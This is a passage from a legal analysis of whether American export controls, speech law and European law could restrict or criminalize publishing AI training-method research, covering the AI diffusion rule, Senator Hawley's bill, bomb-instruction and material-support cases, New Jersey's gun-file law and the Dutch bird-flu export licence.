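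Releasing one open model could also have removed the licence requirement for other companies' closed models. According to the National Law Review, category 4E091 did not cover any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. Suppose a company released an open model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations. The threshold for closed models would then rise from 10^26 to 4 × 10^26, and a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 would no longer need a licence. Developers could also train the open model further, using up to 10^26 operations (a quarter of the original amount), before their new version became subject to control.

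This moving threshold made sense if the aim was to control only what foreigners could not already download, but much less as a safety limit, because it would rise every time somebody released a more dangerous model. It also apparently did not depend on the developer's nationality, so a Chinese company could have loosened the American rule by releasing a large model.

The government never enforced the rule. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of it, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). That month the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told enforcement officials to ignore it. BIS promised to issue a formal notice and a replacement later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

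More than a year later, the eCFR's *§ 740.27 License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, current to August 7, 2026, still contained the rule's exception for friendly destinations and referred to category 4E091. BIS had apparently not finished withdrawing the rule. A developer who relied on BIS's announcement would have a strong defence to a criminal charge, because it would be hard to call her violation willful.

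A newer federal measure on advanced models is voluntary and separate from export licensing. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that in August 2026 the administration completed a framework for reviewing AI models but did not plan to publish it. The framework reportedly excludes open-weight models. If so, two administrations with very different views on AI regulation have both chosen not to restrict open weights.

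### Senator Hawley's bill

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, proposed a much broader control in January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's success alarmed American investors. His *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would ban trade in AI technology and intellectual property with China, forbid many research collaborations, and stop Americans from investing in certain Chinese AI organizations. The bill contains no exclusion for published information or fundamental research.

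The export ban covers any technology or intellectual property that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities. Intellectual property includes every copyrighted work, and a scientific paper is usually copyrighted as soon as it is written. The ban therefore clearly covers the researcher's paper. It might also cover a statistics textbook, because the bill defines AI to include software that uses computation to "make or aid decisions". A willful violation would carry the existing export penalties, including up to 20 years in prison.

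A separate chapter on research would bar Americans from intentionally conducting AI research with any Chinese university, company or government body, or transferring "information relating to research" directly to one. An individual who broke these rules could be fined up to $1 million and would lose federal grants and contracts. A university could be fined up to $100 million. Anyone the government penalized would be ineligible for federal financial assistance for five years. The chapter sets no prison term, but a permanent resident convicted under it could face deportation, because the bill adds the offence to immigration law's list of aggravated felonies.

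The bill would clearly criminalize some ordinary academic work. If the researcher emailed a draft to a co-author at Tsinghua University in Beijing, she would be transferring research information directly to a Chinese university. Current law protects that email if both intend to publish, but the bill would make it an offence. *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, from Senator Hawley's office, mentions only American companies doing research in China or with Chinese companies, but the bill's text also covers universities and individuals.

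It is less clear whether posting a paper on an American website would count as exporting it to China. A prosecutor could argue that it would, because Chinese scientists read these sites too and because officials took a similar view of encryption software in the 1990s. The bill also borrows several definitions from export law but leaves out the best-known exception, and the prosecutor could argue that this was deliberate.

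The researcher's best reply is that the research chapter forbids transfers made "directly" to China, and a public posting is addressed to nobody in particular. The export ban does not use that word, so she would need other arguments against it. She could argue that she did not willfully send anything to China, and that the prosecutor's reading would outlaw open publication of most American computer science under a bill that never mentions publication. A court would want clearer language before accepting that result, for the same reasons it would hesitate to stretch the word "develop" in the Sanders bill.

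The Commerce Department could remove some of the doubt by restoring the exclusion for published research in its regulations for the trade ban, which the bill requires it to write within 90 days. But the Attorney General would write separate regulations for the research chapter, which also lets the government ask a judge to prevent a threatened violation. If the government used this power against a paper, it would be seeking a prior restraint.

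The ban on imports could hurt American researchers even more than the ban on exports. DeepSeek's technical reports are copyrighted works from China that could contribute to AI capabilities, so an American who downloaded one might be importing it illegally. China would lose access to some American methods, but American engineers would be cut off from reports that explain DeepSeek's methods in unusual detail.

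The American Institute of Physics page *Decoupling America’s Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act* (2025) lists no cosponsors for the bill and no action after its introduction. The bill still shows how a legislature could criminalize sharing AI research by leaving out two familiar exceptions.

### Taking secrets from closed models

S. 5252, a bill from August 2026, instead aims to stop foreign adversaries from threatening national security by "extracting key technical features" of closed American models, according to its title in PolicySoup's *Prevent foreign adversaries from threatening the national security of the United States* (2026). Such extraction takes information that a company wants to keep secret. One method is distillation, or training another model on the closed model's answers.

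A bill with that aim should not affect a scientist who publishes her own training method, because she isn't extracting anything from someone else's model. A paper explaining how to extract a closed model's features would come closer to what the bill targets. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls and sanctions, and was still there when PolicySoup recorded its progress.

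As of August 13, 2026, the exclusion for published material had not changed for AI. The only exceptions listed in the eCFR were certain encryption software and certain files for making firearms, which stay under control even when published.

### Removing the exclusion for AI research

The government could model a third exception on those two. BIS could list a class such as "methods that substantially reduce the compute needed to train a frontier model" and keep those methods controlled even after publication. It would also have to amend the fundamental-research rule, which would otherwise still exempt most university papers. And it would have to require a licence for every destination, because a paper posted online for readers in France is also available in China.

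With those changes, the researcher could go to prison for willfully posting her paper without a licence, whatever she thought it would lead to. Export law would then impose the direct ban on publication that MIRI proposes in its treaty.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) probably has enough statutory authority to try to restrict the publication of AI research. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives it broad power over technology and exempts most rules made under the Act from the usual public comment and judicial review, although courts can still hear constitutional claims. The President's emergency economic powers would be a worse basis, because the U.S. Code's *§ 1702. Presidential authorities* bars him from using them to ban the export of "information or informational materials", including publications, in any format. That protection has exceptions, some of which refer to sections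 of an older export law that Congress repealed in 2018.

The existing exceptions are weaker precedents for controlling papers than they appear. The encryption exception covers software. The firearms exception covers files that are "ready for insertion" into a machine that makes the gun or its frame, so a person can still publish an article explaining how a gun works. A similar AI rule might cover model weights or a script that makes an existing model more dangerous. A rule that covered a researcher's prose would go much further, and would face the objections to licensing that the *Bernstein* panel accepted.

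There is a serious case for going that far. American chip controls are meant to limit what Chinese laboratories can train. If a laboratory has 10,000 restricted chips, the researcher's method lets it do what previously required 20,000, which helps it as much as smuggling in another 10,000 would. It is odd to imprison people for the smuggling but allow the method to be published. Publication is also hard to reverse, as the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, noted of model weights in its 2024 report on open models. There is precedent outside America, where Dutch officials have required an export licence for a scientific paper on bird flu.

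The NTIA advised the government to collect evidence on open weights and compare it with set thresholds before changing its approach. It did not recommend immediate restrictions. The same approach would be sensible for papers. Officials who wanted to control a class of methods would first have to show that foreign laboratories were getting them through publication rather than hiring, products or independent discovery.

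Under the deemed-export rule, if a method needed a licence for China, a professor might need one to teach it to a Chinese student in her own laboratory. American AI departments depend heavily on foreign students, and some of them would go elsewhere to do the same research. The government could exempt teaching, but then students would take much of the controlled knowledge with them when they left the country.

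Export control is also better suited to competition between countries than to enforcing a ban on superintelligence. Its purpose is to keep a technology from foreigners while leaving Americans free to use it. Even if BIS refused the researcher a licence to publish, she could give her method to an American company that wanted to build a superintelligence, provided the company kept it from foreigners.

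## When publishing instructions is a crime

Export rules mostly control which foreigners receive information. A few other American laws, covering bombs, terrorist groups and files for printing guns, punish people for giving out instructions even inside the country. These laws come closest to the preparatory offence that a legislature might write for AI research. Prosecutors have usually had to prove that the defendant wanted the information to help a crime, or knew something specific about the person receiving it. A university researcher who posts a cheaper training method in the hope of better medicine has no such purpose and doesn't know who will read it.

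### Incitement and speech that is part of a crime

The Supreme Court's main rule about speech that may lead to crime comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, invited a television crew to a rally and said the Klan might have to take revenge on the government. Ohio convicted him under a law against advocating violence as a means of political reform, and the Court threw out the conviction. It held that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if he intends to produce imminent lawless action and his words are likely to produce it.

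The Court applied this test strictly four years later, in *Hess v. Indiana*. A man at an anti-war protest had shouted that the crowd would take the street later. The Court held that he had at most advocated illegal action "at some indefinite future time", and that he had not addressed any particular person or group.

The researcher's paper would not meet this test. Even if she hoped that somebody would build a superintelligence, the work would take months, and she could not know whether any reader would attempt it. But a prosecutor could reply that *Brandenburg* is about advocacy, and that her paper explains how to do something without urging anyone to do it.

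In a report to Congress on bomb manuals, the Department of Justice (1997) argued that courts protect advocacy of a crime unless the crime is imminent because advocacy is often close to politics and its effects are often remote and speculative. It argued that neither reason has much force when someone deliberately gives practical help to a criminal. For example, a court can convict a man of aiding tax fraud even if he taught his neighbour how to cheat six months before the tax return was due.

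The principle behind such convictions comes from *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949). A union in Kansas City picketed an ice company to make it stop supplying non-union sellers, which would have broken Missouri's law against restraint of trade. The picketers' signs were truthful, but the Supreme Court upheld an order to stop the picketing because their speech was an integral part of illegal conduct. The same reasoning lets the government punish bribery, conspiracy and aiding a crime, even though people commit these crimes largely with words.

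The Department of Justice gave the example of an architecture professor who has the blueprint of a bank. He can legally show it to his students. But if he gives it to robbers to help them rob the bank, and they do, he is an accomplice, even if he copied the blueprint from a newspaper.

Our researcher is like the professor teaching his students. A legislature could not change that just by making publication a crime and then calling her paper integral to it, because the same reasoning would remove protection from any speech the legislature chose to ban. The *Giboney* rule makes sense only if the speech helps some other crime. The Court's refusal to accept the label of "conduct" for speech in *Chiles v. Salazar* supports this reading.

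So her paper is neither incitement nor, on these facts, part of a crime. Under the more general rule that applies to it, the government can punish people for publishing true, lawfully obtained information only if doing so serves an interest "of the highest order" and the law is narrowly tailored. The Department of Justice found that courts had consistently refused to hold publishers liable merely because misuse was foreseeable, even when a reader copied a dangerous act or was harmed by following instructions.

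### Bomb instructions

Congress asked for the Justice Department's report after the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995. Someone posted a recipe for a similar bomb on the internet within hours of the attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003). Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed up to 20 years in prison for anyone who teaches bomb-making or distributes information about it and "intends or knows" that the information will be used for a crime. The Senate approved her proposal, but negotiators from the two chambers replaced it with a study. An attempt to restore her proposal failed 51 to 48.

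The Department of Justice supported a new law but thought Feinstein's wording was too broad. Anyone who publishes an encyclopedia or trains people to use explosives in mining can foresee that somebody may misuse the information. If "knows" included that awareness, the law would cover almost everything written on the subject. The department found at least 50 publications about explosives and similar weapons in the Library of Congress, and it noted that a 1918 guide to clearing rocks from farmland could also help a bomber.

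In 1999 Congress passed a narrower version, now section 842(p) of title 18 of the U.S. Code. It covers information about making or using explosives, destructive devices and weapons of mass destruction, and it creates two offences:

- **Intent:** distributing the information with the intent that it be used for a federal crime of violence.
- **Knowledge:** giving the information to someone "knowing that such person intends" to use it for a federal crime of violence.

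Each offence carries up to 20 years in prison, and a person can be guilty of either one even if nobody builds a weapon. Section 842(p) is therefore an example of a preparatory offence that a person can commit by publishing.

Knowledge of a future event normally requires practical certainty, and a seller can rarely be that sure a customer will carry out his plan. For the knowledge offence, the Department of Justice therefore suggested asking what the seller knew about the customer's *present* intention. She would have the required knowledge if she was aware of a high probability that he meant to commit a crime, for instance because he had told her so. She would have to refuse that customer, but she could go on selling the book to everyone else.

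Even this limited duty restricts speech. The law professor Kent Greenawalt, whom the department quoted, thought it only a small loss of freedom to forbid people to share information that they *want* someone to use for a crime. Silencing people who have no such wish is more serious. They may also keep quiet when the risk of a crime is slight, because they don't trust prosecutors and juries to judge fairly what they believed.

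The department had proposed to cover giving information to a "particular person", but Congress changed this to "any person", which could matter for online publication. A prosecutor could argue that posting a document online gives it to every reader, including one whose plans the author knows about. On that reading, an author who learned that a single dangerous person was waiting for her paper could not publish it. The department had tried to avoid that result, and a court would have good reason to avoid it too.

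The intent offence applies more easily to public writing, but its constitutionality is less certain there. The Department of Justice acknowledged that a publisher and an unknown reader do not act together like accomplices, and that a book may be equally dangerous whatever its author hopes. It still thought the government could punish someone who published in order to help criminals. Its best support was *Haig v. Agee* (1981), in which the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect a former CIA officer's campaign to expose American agents. But the government had only revoked his passport, so the case offers only modest support for imprisoning an author.

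Prosecutions have been few, and guilty pleas have left the hard constitutional question largely unanswered. In 2003 Sherman Austin, who ran an anarchist website in California, received a year in prison for hosting bomb instructions that someone else had written. Rodney Coronado, an animal-rights activist, went to trial in 2007 for telling an audience in San Diego how he had made a fire bomb. The jury deadlocked, and he later pleaded guilty and received a year and a day. Beau Merryman, a 21-year-old Texan, received 41 months in prison in 2022 after pleading guilty to distributing information about explosives, according to *Marion County Man Sentenced for Distributing Bombmaking Instructions* (2022), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Texas.

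TRAC, which compiles federal court records, counted 12 convictions under all of section 842 in the 2026 fiscal year through June. Most of the section deals with other matters, such as selling explosives without a licence, so fewer than 12 probably involved instructions.

Section 842(p) does not cover AI research. A training method is not information about a weapon as the law defines one, and building a superintelligence would not be a federal crime of violence unless Congress made it one. To criminalize publishing AI research, Congress would have to write a similar law for it.

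In one respect, the government would have a stronger case against the researcher than against a publisher of bomb manuals. The Department of Justice thought a general ban on such manuals would almost certainly fail because the same information was already in libraries. When the researcher posts her method, she may be the only person who has it. But a blogger who explained the method a month later could argue that it was already public in her paper.

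### The murder manual

The best-known case about criminal instructions, *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), was a civil lawsuit. Paladin Press sold *Hit Man*, a guide to contract killing. James Perry bought it and followed some of its instructions when he killed three people in Maryland in 1993. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

To get a quick ruling on the First Amendment, Paladin conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it had intended and known that criminals would use the book to plan and commit murders. It maintained that it knew nothing about Perry's plans, and that it also sold the book to novelists, police officers and people who only fantasized about crime. The trial judge ruled in 1996 that the First Amendment protected Paladin despite this concession.

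The Department of Justice thought he was wrong, and in November 1997 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit reversed his decision. Judge J. Michael Luttig held that *Brandenburg* does not protect someone who intentionally helps a murderer by giving him detailed instructions. Luttig thought a jury could find the necessary intent from Paladin's concession, and also from the book's contents and the way Paladin marketed it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Paladin settled in 1999, paying the families several million dollars and withdrawing the book, so no jury decided whether Paladin was liable.

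This decision is narrower than it may seem, because few publishers would concede that they meant to help murderers. Luttig accepted that the First Amendment might require proof of real intent, not just the foreseeability that is often enough in civil cases. He also thought plaintiffs would almost never have such proof against ordinary publishers and broadcasters.

His willingness to infer intent from a book is more worrying for some AI authors. The Department of Justice had listed similar evidence: a manual that states a criminal purpose, advertising aimed at criminals, or a business that earns more when its customers commit more crimes. A guide to hiding a large training run from inspectors might state its purpose in the title, but the researcher's paper contains nothing like that.

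### Expert advice to terrorist groups

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a broader restriction. Federal law prohibits knowingly giving "material support or resources" to any foreign organization that the Secretary of State has designated as terrorist. Support includes training and expert advice based on scientific, technical or other specialized knowledge. The defendant must know that the organization is designated or engages in terrorism, but she can be guilty even if she wants to prevent violence. The maximum sentence is normally 20 years.

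The Humanitarian Law Project, a small Los Angeles group, wanted to teach the PKK, a Kurdish organization fighting the Turkish government, how to use international law peacefully and petition the United Nations. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that Congress could prohibit this. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that peaceful help could give the PKK legitimacy and free up resources for violence. The Court applied a more demanding test than intermediate scrutiny because the group wanted to engage in speech, but it gave considerable weight to the government's judgment about the danger.

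The law applied only to help that people gave in coordination with a designated organization or under its direction, so anyone could still speak or write independently in the PKK's favor. Roberts added that a ban on independent speech might be unconstitutional even if the government could show that such speech helped terrorists. The dissenters thought the law already went too far, and Justice Stephen Breyer would have required the government to prove that the defendants knew or intended that their teaching would help the group's violent activities.

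This decision would be more useful to a government than *Rice*. Congress could have officials keep a list of foreign laboratories that were trying to build superintelligence, and make it a crime to advise those laboratories on training models. If a researcher helped one of them with a cancer project, the government could argue that its engineers would also use what they learned to build superintelligence. That argument is at least as plausible as the one Roberts accepted.

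But the decision gives the government little help against her public paper. The researcher writes it independently, so a law of this kind would not cover it, even if every engineer at a listed laboratory read it. Roberts also left open whether Congress could apply the same rule to support for domestic organizations, and many of the leading AI laboratories are American.

### New Jersey's law on gun files

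New Jersey has gone further than Congress in one respect, by punishing the distribution of certain files regardless of what anyone plans to do with them. Since November 2018, it has been a crime to give anyone in the state digital instructions that "may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make a gun or certain parts, unless the recipient is a registered or licensed gun manufacturer.

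The provision does not say what a defendant must know or intend. New Jersey's criminal code generally requires knowledge in such cases, so a defendant would probably have to know what kind of file she was distributing. She would not have to know that the recipient intended to hurt anyone. The law depends on whether the recipient has a licence, which is much easier to prove than his intentions.

Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes such files, challenged the law together with the Second Amendment Foundation and lost in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit in February 2026. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Cheryl Krause (2026) rejected their claim that the First Amendment covers all computer code. People who want First Amendment protection must show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. A judge should consider what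 kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what the code conveys. If the code is purely functional, the First Amendment does not apply, so the government need not satisfy even intermediate scrutiny.

This is less generous than *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the encryption case in which the Sixth Circuit compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. Krause replied that a score, unlike a program, has no purely functional use. She also dismissed the well-known sentence in *Sorrell* that creating and spreading information is speech, calling it dictum, a remark that did not decide the case. The researcher could still cite that sentence, but a court in New Jersey or Pennsylvania would give it less weight.

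Her prose should be safe under either approach. Krause mentioned *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which the court contrasted a book about mushrooms with pilots' charts. The court regarded the charts as technical tools, like a compass, and the book as pure thought and expression. A paper explaining a training method is much more like the book. The script that carries out the method might be closer to the charts, depending on whether people read it or only run it.

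Supporters and opponents of New Jersey's law have described the ruling very differently. The gun-control organization Everytown had supported the state, and Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* treats the ruling as a clear victory. The Second Amendment Foundation complains in *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) that the judges relied largely on "legal technicalities" and supposed gaps in the facts.

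The foundation is right that the court never decided whether gun files are speech. The complaint listed many types of file without explaining what they contained, and the challengers turned down a chance to add details. But the ruling puts a new burden on anyone who publishes code, and *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), an article on a University of Richmond law journal's website, aptly calls it both a new test and a new obstacle. An AI researcher could probably meet that burden for her own script by showing that her colleagues read such scripts to understand and check each other's experiments.

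The ruling may also interest anyone trying to write a clear law about AI. Defense Distributed argued that "may be used" was too vague, because a file that is useful to one programmer can be useless to another. Krause disagreed because the law covers a narrow group of files, and whether someone can use a file to program a printer to make a gun is a question of fact. She thought the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt would deal with close cases.

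This wording would be hard to adapt to superintelligence, because nobody could test whether a script "may be used" to build a system that doesn't yet exist. A legislature could instead cover scripts that may be used for a training run above 10^25 operations, which is at least testable. But the same script can often run on eight chips or on thousands, so the law would cover a lot of ordinary training software.

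The Supreme Court may still change the result. In its petition, Defense Distributed (2026) argues that the appeals courts now disagree about when code counts as speech, and asks whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". New Jersey at first chose not to respond. The justices requested a response in September, and the state filed its opposition on November 25, according to the docket in the Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). By early December the Court had not announced whether it would hear the case. The request suggests that at least one justice was interested, although the Court rejects most petitions even after asking for a response.

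### Facilitation, recklessness and general awareness

To avoid these narrow rules, a legislature might use a broader verb and prohibit "facilitating" or "encouraging" the development of superintelligence. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court considered a similar law, which makes it illegal to "encourage or induce" noncitizens to live in the country unlawfully. Helaman Hansen had taken money from more than 450 noncitizens by falsely promising them citizenship through adult adoption. He argued that the law was overbroad because it would also punish someone who simply advised an immigrant to stay.

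The Court upheld the law, seven to two, by reading it narrowly. Justice Amy Coney Barrett gave "encourage or induce" its criminal-law meaning, which covers only people who solicit or facilitate a particular illegal act and intend to bring it about. A court would probably interpret a law against encouraging superintelligence the same way. The researcher has no such intent, so that law would not cover her paper.

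*Counterman v. Colorado*, decided the same month, would help a prosecutor more. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of frightening messages to a singer he had never met. The Court held that Colorado had to prove he was at least reckless, meaning he was aware that others could regard his messages as threats of violence and sent them anyway. Recklessness can therefore be enough for at least one crime committed by speaking. S. 5493 would apply the same standard to people who develop banned systems, and a legislature might want to extend it to people who publish methods.

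But threats differ from scientific papers in ways that matter to the Court. A threat frightens its target directly and has little value to anyone. A correct training method is useful to many people and does harm only if a stranger later misuses it. Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the majority opinion, also noted that incitement still requires intent, because a lower standard could punish political dissent. The Department of Justice had also objected to a recklessness standard in 1997, on the grounds that a jury that disliked a publication might find its author reckless even if the risk was slight, and authors who expected this would stop publishing.

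In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They argued that the companies knew the group was using their services to recruit members and raise money. The Court unanimously held that this general awareness of misuse did not make the companies accomplices in the attack, because they had provided the same services to everyone and had not consciously taken part in the attack to help it succeed.

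The Court took the same approach in June 2025, when it unanimously rejected Mexico's claim that American gun manufacturers had aided trafficking. Mexico alleged that the companies continued to supply the market even though they knew some dealers were selling to traffickers. Kagan wrote that a merchant does not become an accomplice just because he knows some customers will misuse his goods.

These two decisions interpret ordinary rules about aiding wrongdoing, so Congress could write a broader law, but any such law that covered speech would have to satisfy the First Amendment. The Court's main recent speech decisions have not made that easier, and none reduced what prosecutors must prove about a publisher's state of mind. *Paxton* (2025) and *Chiles* (2026) concerned which level of scrutiny applies. In *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025), the Court accepted the government's predictions about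 national security and upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. But the Court found that law's main justification neutral toward what users said, which would be hard to claim for a ban on papers about training methods.

### What an AI researcher would have to know

Suppose Congress copied section 842(p) and made it a crime to explain a training method to someone while knowing that he intended to build a superintelligence. The prosecution would have to prove that the researcher knew a particular recipient had that intention. Even being certain that some laboratory would misuse the method would not be enough, because she would not know which one.

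It would also be hard to prove what the recipient intended. A bomber knows that he is making a bomb, but an engineer who trains a larger model may believe that it will fall well short of superintelligence. If the engineer doesn't intend to commit the crime, the researcher can't know that he does. The law would work better if it referred to something both could recognize, such as using more than 10^25 operations to train a model without the required permission.

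With that change, a prosecutor could win a case about private help. For example, an engineer might email the researcher to say that his company is secretly running an illegal training job and can't get her method to work at that scale. If she replied with a solution, she would be doing so knowing who he is and what he intends. She would also take a serious risk if she posted the solution online the same evening and sent him a link, because a jury could conclude that she had given it to him.

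The researcher could not protect herself by deliberately avoiding the truth. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court treated willful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. A person is willfully blind if she believes that a fact is probably true and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. But the researcher is not willfully blind just because she doesn't investigate the thousands of strangers who download her paper.

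The table applies three possible AI laws to things she might do. The bomb model uses the threshold just described and also covers people who intend their information to help an illegal run. The support model prohibits advising laboratories that are on a government list. The gun-file model prohibits giving anyone without a licence training scripts that can exceed the threshold.

| What she does | Bomb model | Support model | Gun-file model |
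|---|---|---|---|
| Posts the paper, hoping for better medicine | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Posts a working script with it | Lawful | Lawful | A crime |
| Advises a listed laboratory, believing it does only medical work | Lawful | A crime | Lawful if she sends no script |
| Explains the method to an engineer who has told her about his illegal run | A crime | A crime only if his laboratory is listed | Lawful if she sends no script |
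| Posts the paper so that strangers can break the law | A crime, if the First Amendment allows it | Lawful | Lawful |

If a law on AI research followed the bans on bomb-making instructions or material support, a researcher could obey it by refusing to help a particular person or organization. A law like New Jersey's on gun files would be more restrictive because she can't check the licence of everyone who visits a public website. Defense Distributed screens its visitors and refuses to send its gun files to unlicensed people in New Jersey. A university could do something similar with training scripts, but then other researchers would need a licence to check the results.

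None of the three models would make it a crime for a researcher to post her paper in the hope of better medicine. To punish her, a legislature would have to hold her responsible for what an unknown reader might do with a true and useful method. The Supreme Court has never upheld a criminal conviction on that basis, so the government would have to persuade the Court that the danger from superintelligence justifies a new exception.

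## The 2011 bird-flu papers and European law

The Supreme Court's free-speech rules don't bind other countries, and many other democracies give their governments more power to restrict what people publish. In 2012, for example, the Netherlands required a virologist to get an export licence before sending a paper about bird flu to an American journal. An American advisory board had already asked him to leave out parts of it. The paper eventually appeared in full and nobody was prosecuted, but the dispute is the nearest European parallel to a ban on publishing an AI method.

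### A request to leave out the details

In 2011 two teams with American government funding wrote papers about H5N1, a bird flu that had killed more than half of the few hundred people known to have caught it. Both teams had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers often use as a model for humans. Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, sent his to *Nature*.

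American health officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the manuscripts. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but omit details of the methods, which would be available separately to approved researchers, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. The board had no legal authority over either journal, as Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

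The researchers reluctantly agreed to this and so lost some legal protection. Export controls largely exempt open science, but once publication was on hold, both American and Dutch controls applied to the manuscripts. When the board met again in March, foreign experts could read the new drafts only under special export licences, on paper copies they had to return, according to WGBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012).

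The plan also lacked a system for deciding who could see the missing details and for sending the details to them. The editor of *Science*, Bruce Alberts, said that many influenza researchers needed the details to protect the public, and that without such a system his journal would publish in full by default. A meeting organized by the World Health Organization in February had also favoured full publication.

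In March the board considered revised manuscripts and changed its advice. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The majority thought that understanding the mutations might improve disease surveillance, and that countries would cooperate against a pandemic only if they shared information freely. The minority thought Fouchier's paper could enable misuse in the near term, and doubted that the world's surveillance was good enough to benefit from it. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

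### The Dutch licence

Fouchier faced another obstacle before June: EU law requires a licence to export listed "dual-use" items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. The list included highly pathogenic H5 bird-flu viruses. In March 2012 Dutch ministers told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that sending detailed information about the virus outside the EU also required a licence.

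Fouchier said he didn't need an export licence. A ministry spokeswoman warned that exporting without one could bring up to six years in prison or a €78,000 fine. He applied after a closed meeting in The Hague between officials, scientists and security experts, and the government granted the licence on April 27, citing, among other reasons, the American board's new advice. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, describes this as the first time a European government had required a scientist to get an export permit before submitting a manuscript to an international journal. The government later acknowledged to the Tweede Kamer that it had raised the requirement very late.

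The Erasmus Medical Center challenged the licence requirement even though Fouchier had his licence. It relied on the EU rules' exemptions for information "in the public domain" and for "basic scientific research". The District Court of Noord-Holland rejected both arguments in September 2013. The court thought judges should read the exemptions narrowly because the regulation's priority was to stop the spread of weapons.

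Fouchier's lawyer argued that the first exemption applied because the methods were already well known. The court answered that the study went beyond known methods, and that *Science*'s willingness to publish it was a sign of its novelty. By that reasoning, the exemption can hardly ever protect a new paper, because a journal's acceptance is evidence that the work isn't in the public domain yet.

The second exemption covers work done mainly to learn fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim". The court counted creating an airborne virus as a practical aim. It added that researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic research, because letting them do so would undermine the Netherlands' duty under a UN Security Council resolution to prevent the spread of biological weapons.

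If the EU added frontier training methods to its export control list, a university researcher in Rotterdam with a cheaper way to train AI models would have a weak case under this judgment, because her method is new and has an obvious practical aim. American export rules would exempt her paper because she intends to publish it. She could not avoid the EU rules by posting the paper on her website, since making technology available electronically to people outside the EU also counts as exporting it.

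In mid-2015 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal set aside the district court's judgment without deciding whether the work was basic research. It held that the district court should not have considered the merits, because Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it, and so had suffered no damage and had no remaining legal interest in the case.

The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer that the export-control system remained intact and that requiring a licence was not in itself a ban on publication. But the only judgment supporting the government's reading of the exemptions no longer stood. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher interviewed in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), thought scientists commonly believed they still needed a licence. A scientist who disputed this would have to go to court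 before applying for one, and might wait years to publish.

Daniel Bernstein's encryption case ended in much the same way, with the scientist largely satisfied and the legal question undecided.

### Article 10 and the EU Charter

The Dutch litigation was mainly about the wording of the export rules, so it largely leaves open whether such a licence is compatible with freedom of expression. In Europe that depends first on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds Britain and every EU country. Article 10 protects the freedom to receive and impart information and, unlike the First Amendment, states when a government may limit it.

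A restriction must first be "prescribed by law". People must be able to find the rule and foresee, with legal advice if necessary, what it will mean for them. It must also pursue one of the aims that Article 10 lists, which include national security, public safety, preventing crime and protecting health. Finally, it must be "necessary in a democratic society". The European Court of Human Rights takes this to mean that the restriction meets a pressing social need and is proportionate to its aim, and that the government's reasons for it are relevant and sufficient.

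The Strasbourg court decides most cases on the third requirement. As in strict scrutiny, the judges ask whether a milder measure would be enough, but they don't start by presuming that a content-based law is invalid. If one would, that counts against the government, but the government doesn't always lose. The judges also leave national authorities some latitude, called the margin of appreciation, which tends to be wider for national security than for political debate.

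The European Court of Human Rights does not forbid prior restraints either, though it examines them closely. *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991) concerned an order by British judges that stopped newspapers from printing extracts from *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a former MI5 officer. The court accepted the ban for the period before the book came out in the United States but ruled against it for the period afterwards, when the contents were no longer secret. It reached a similar result in *Vereniging Weekblad Bluf! v. the Netherlands* (1995), where Dutch authorities had seized a magazine containing a secret-service report, but the editors had reprinted it and sold about 2,500 copies on the streets of Amsterdam.

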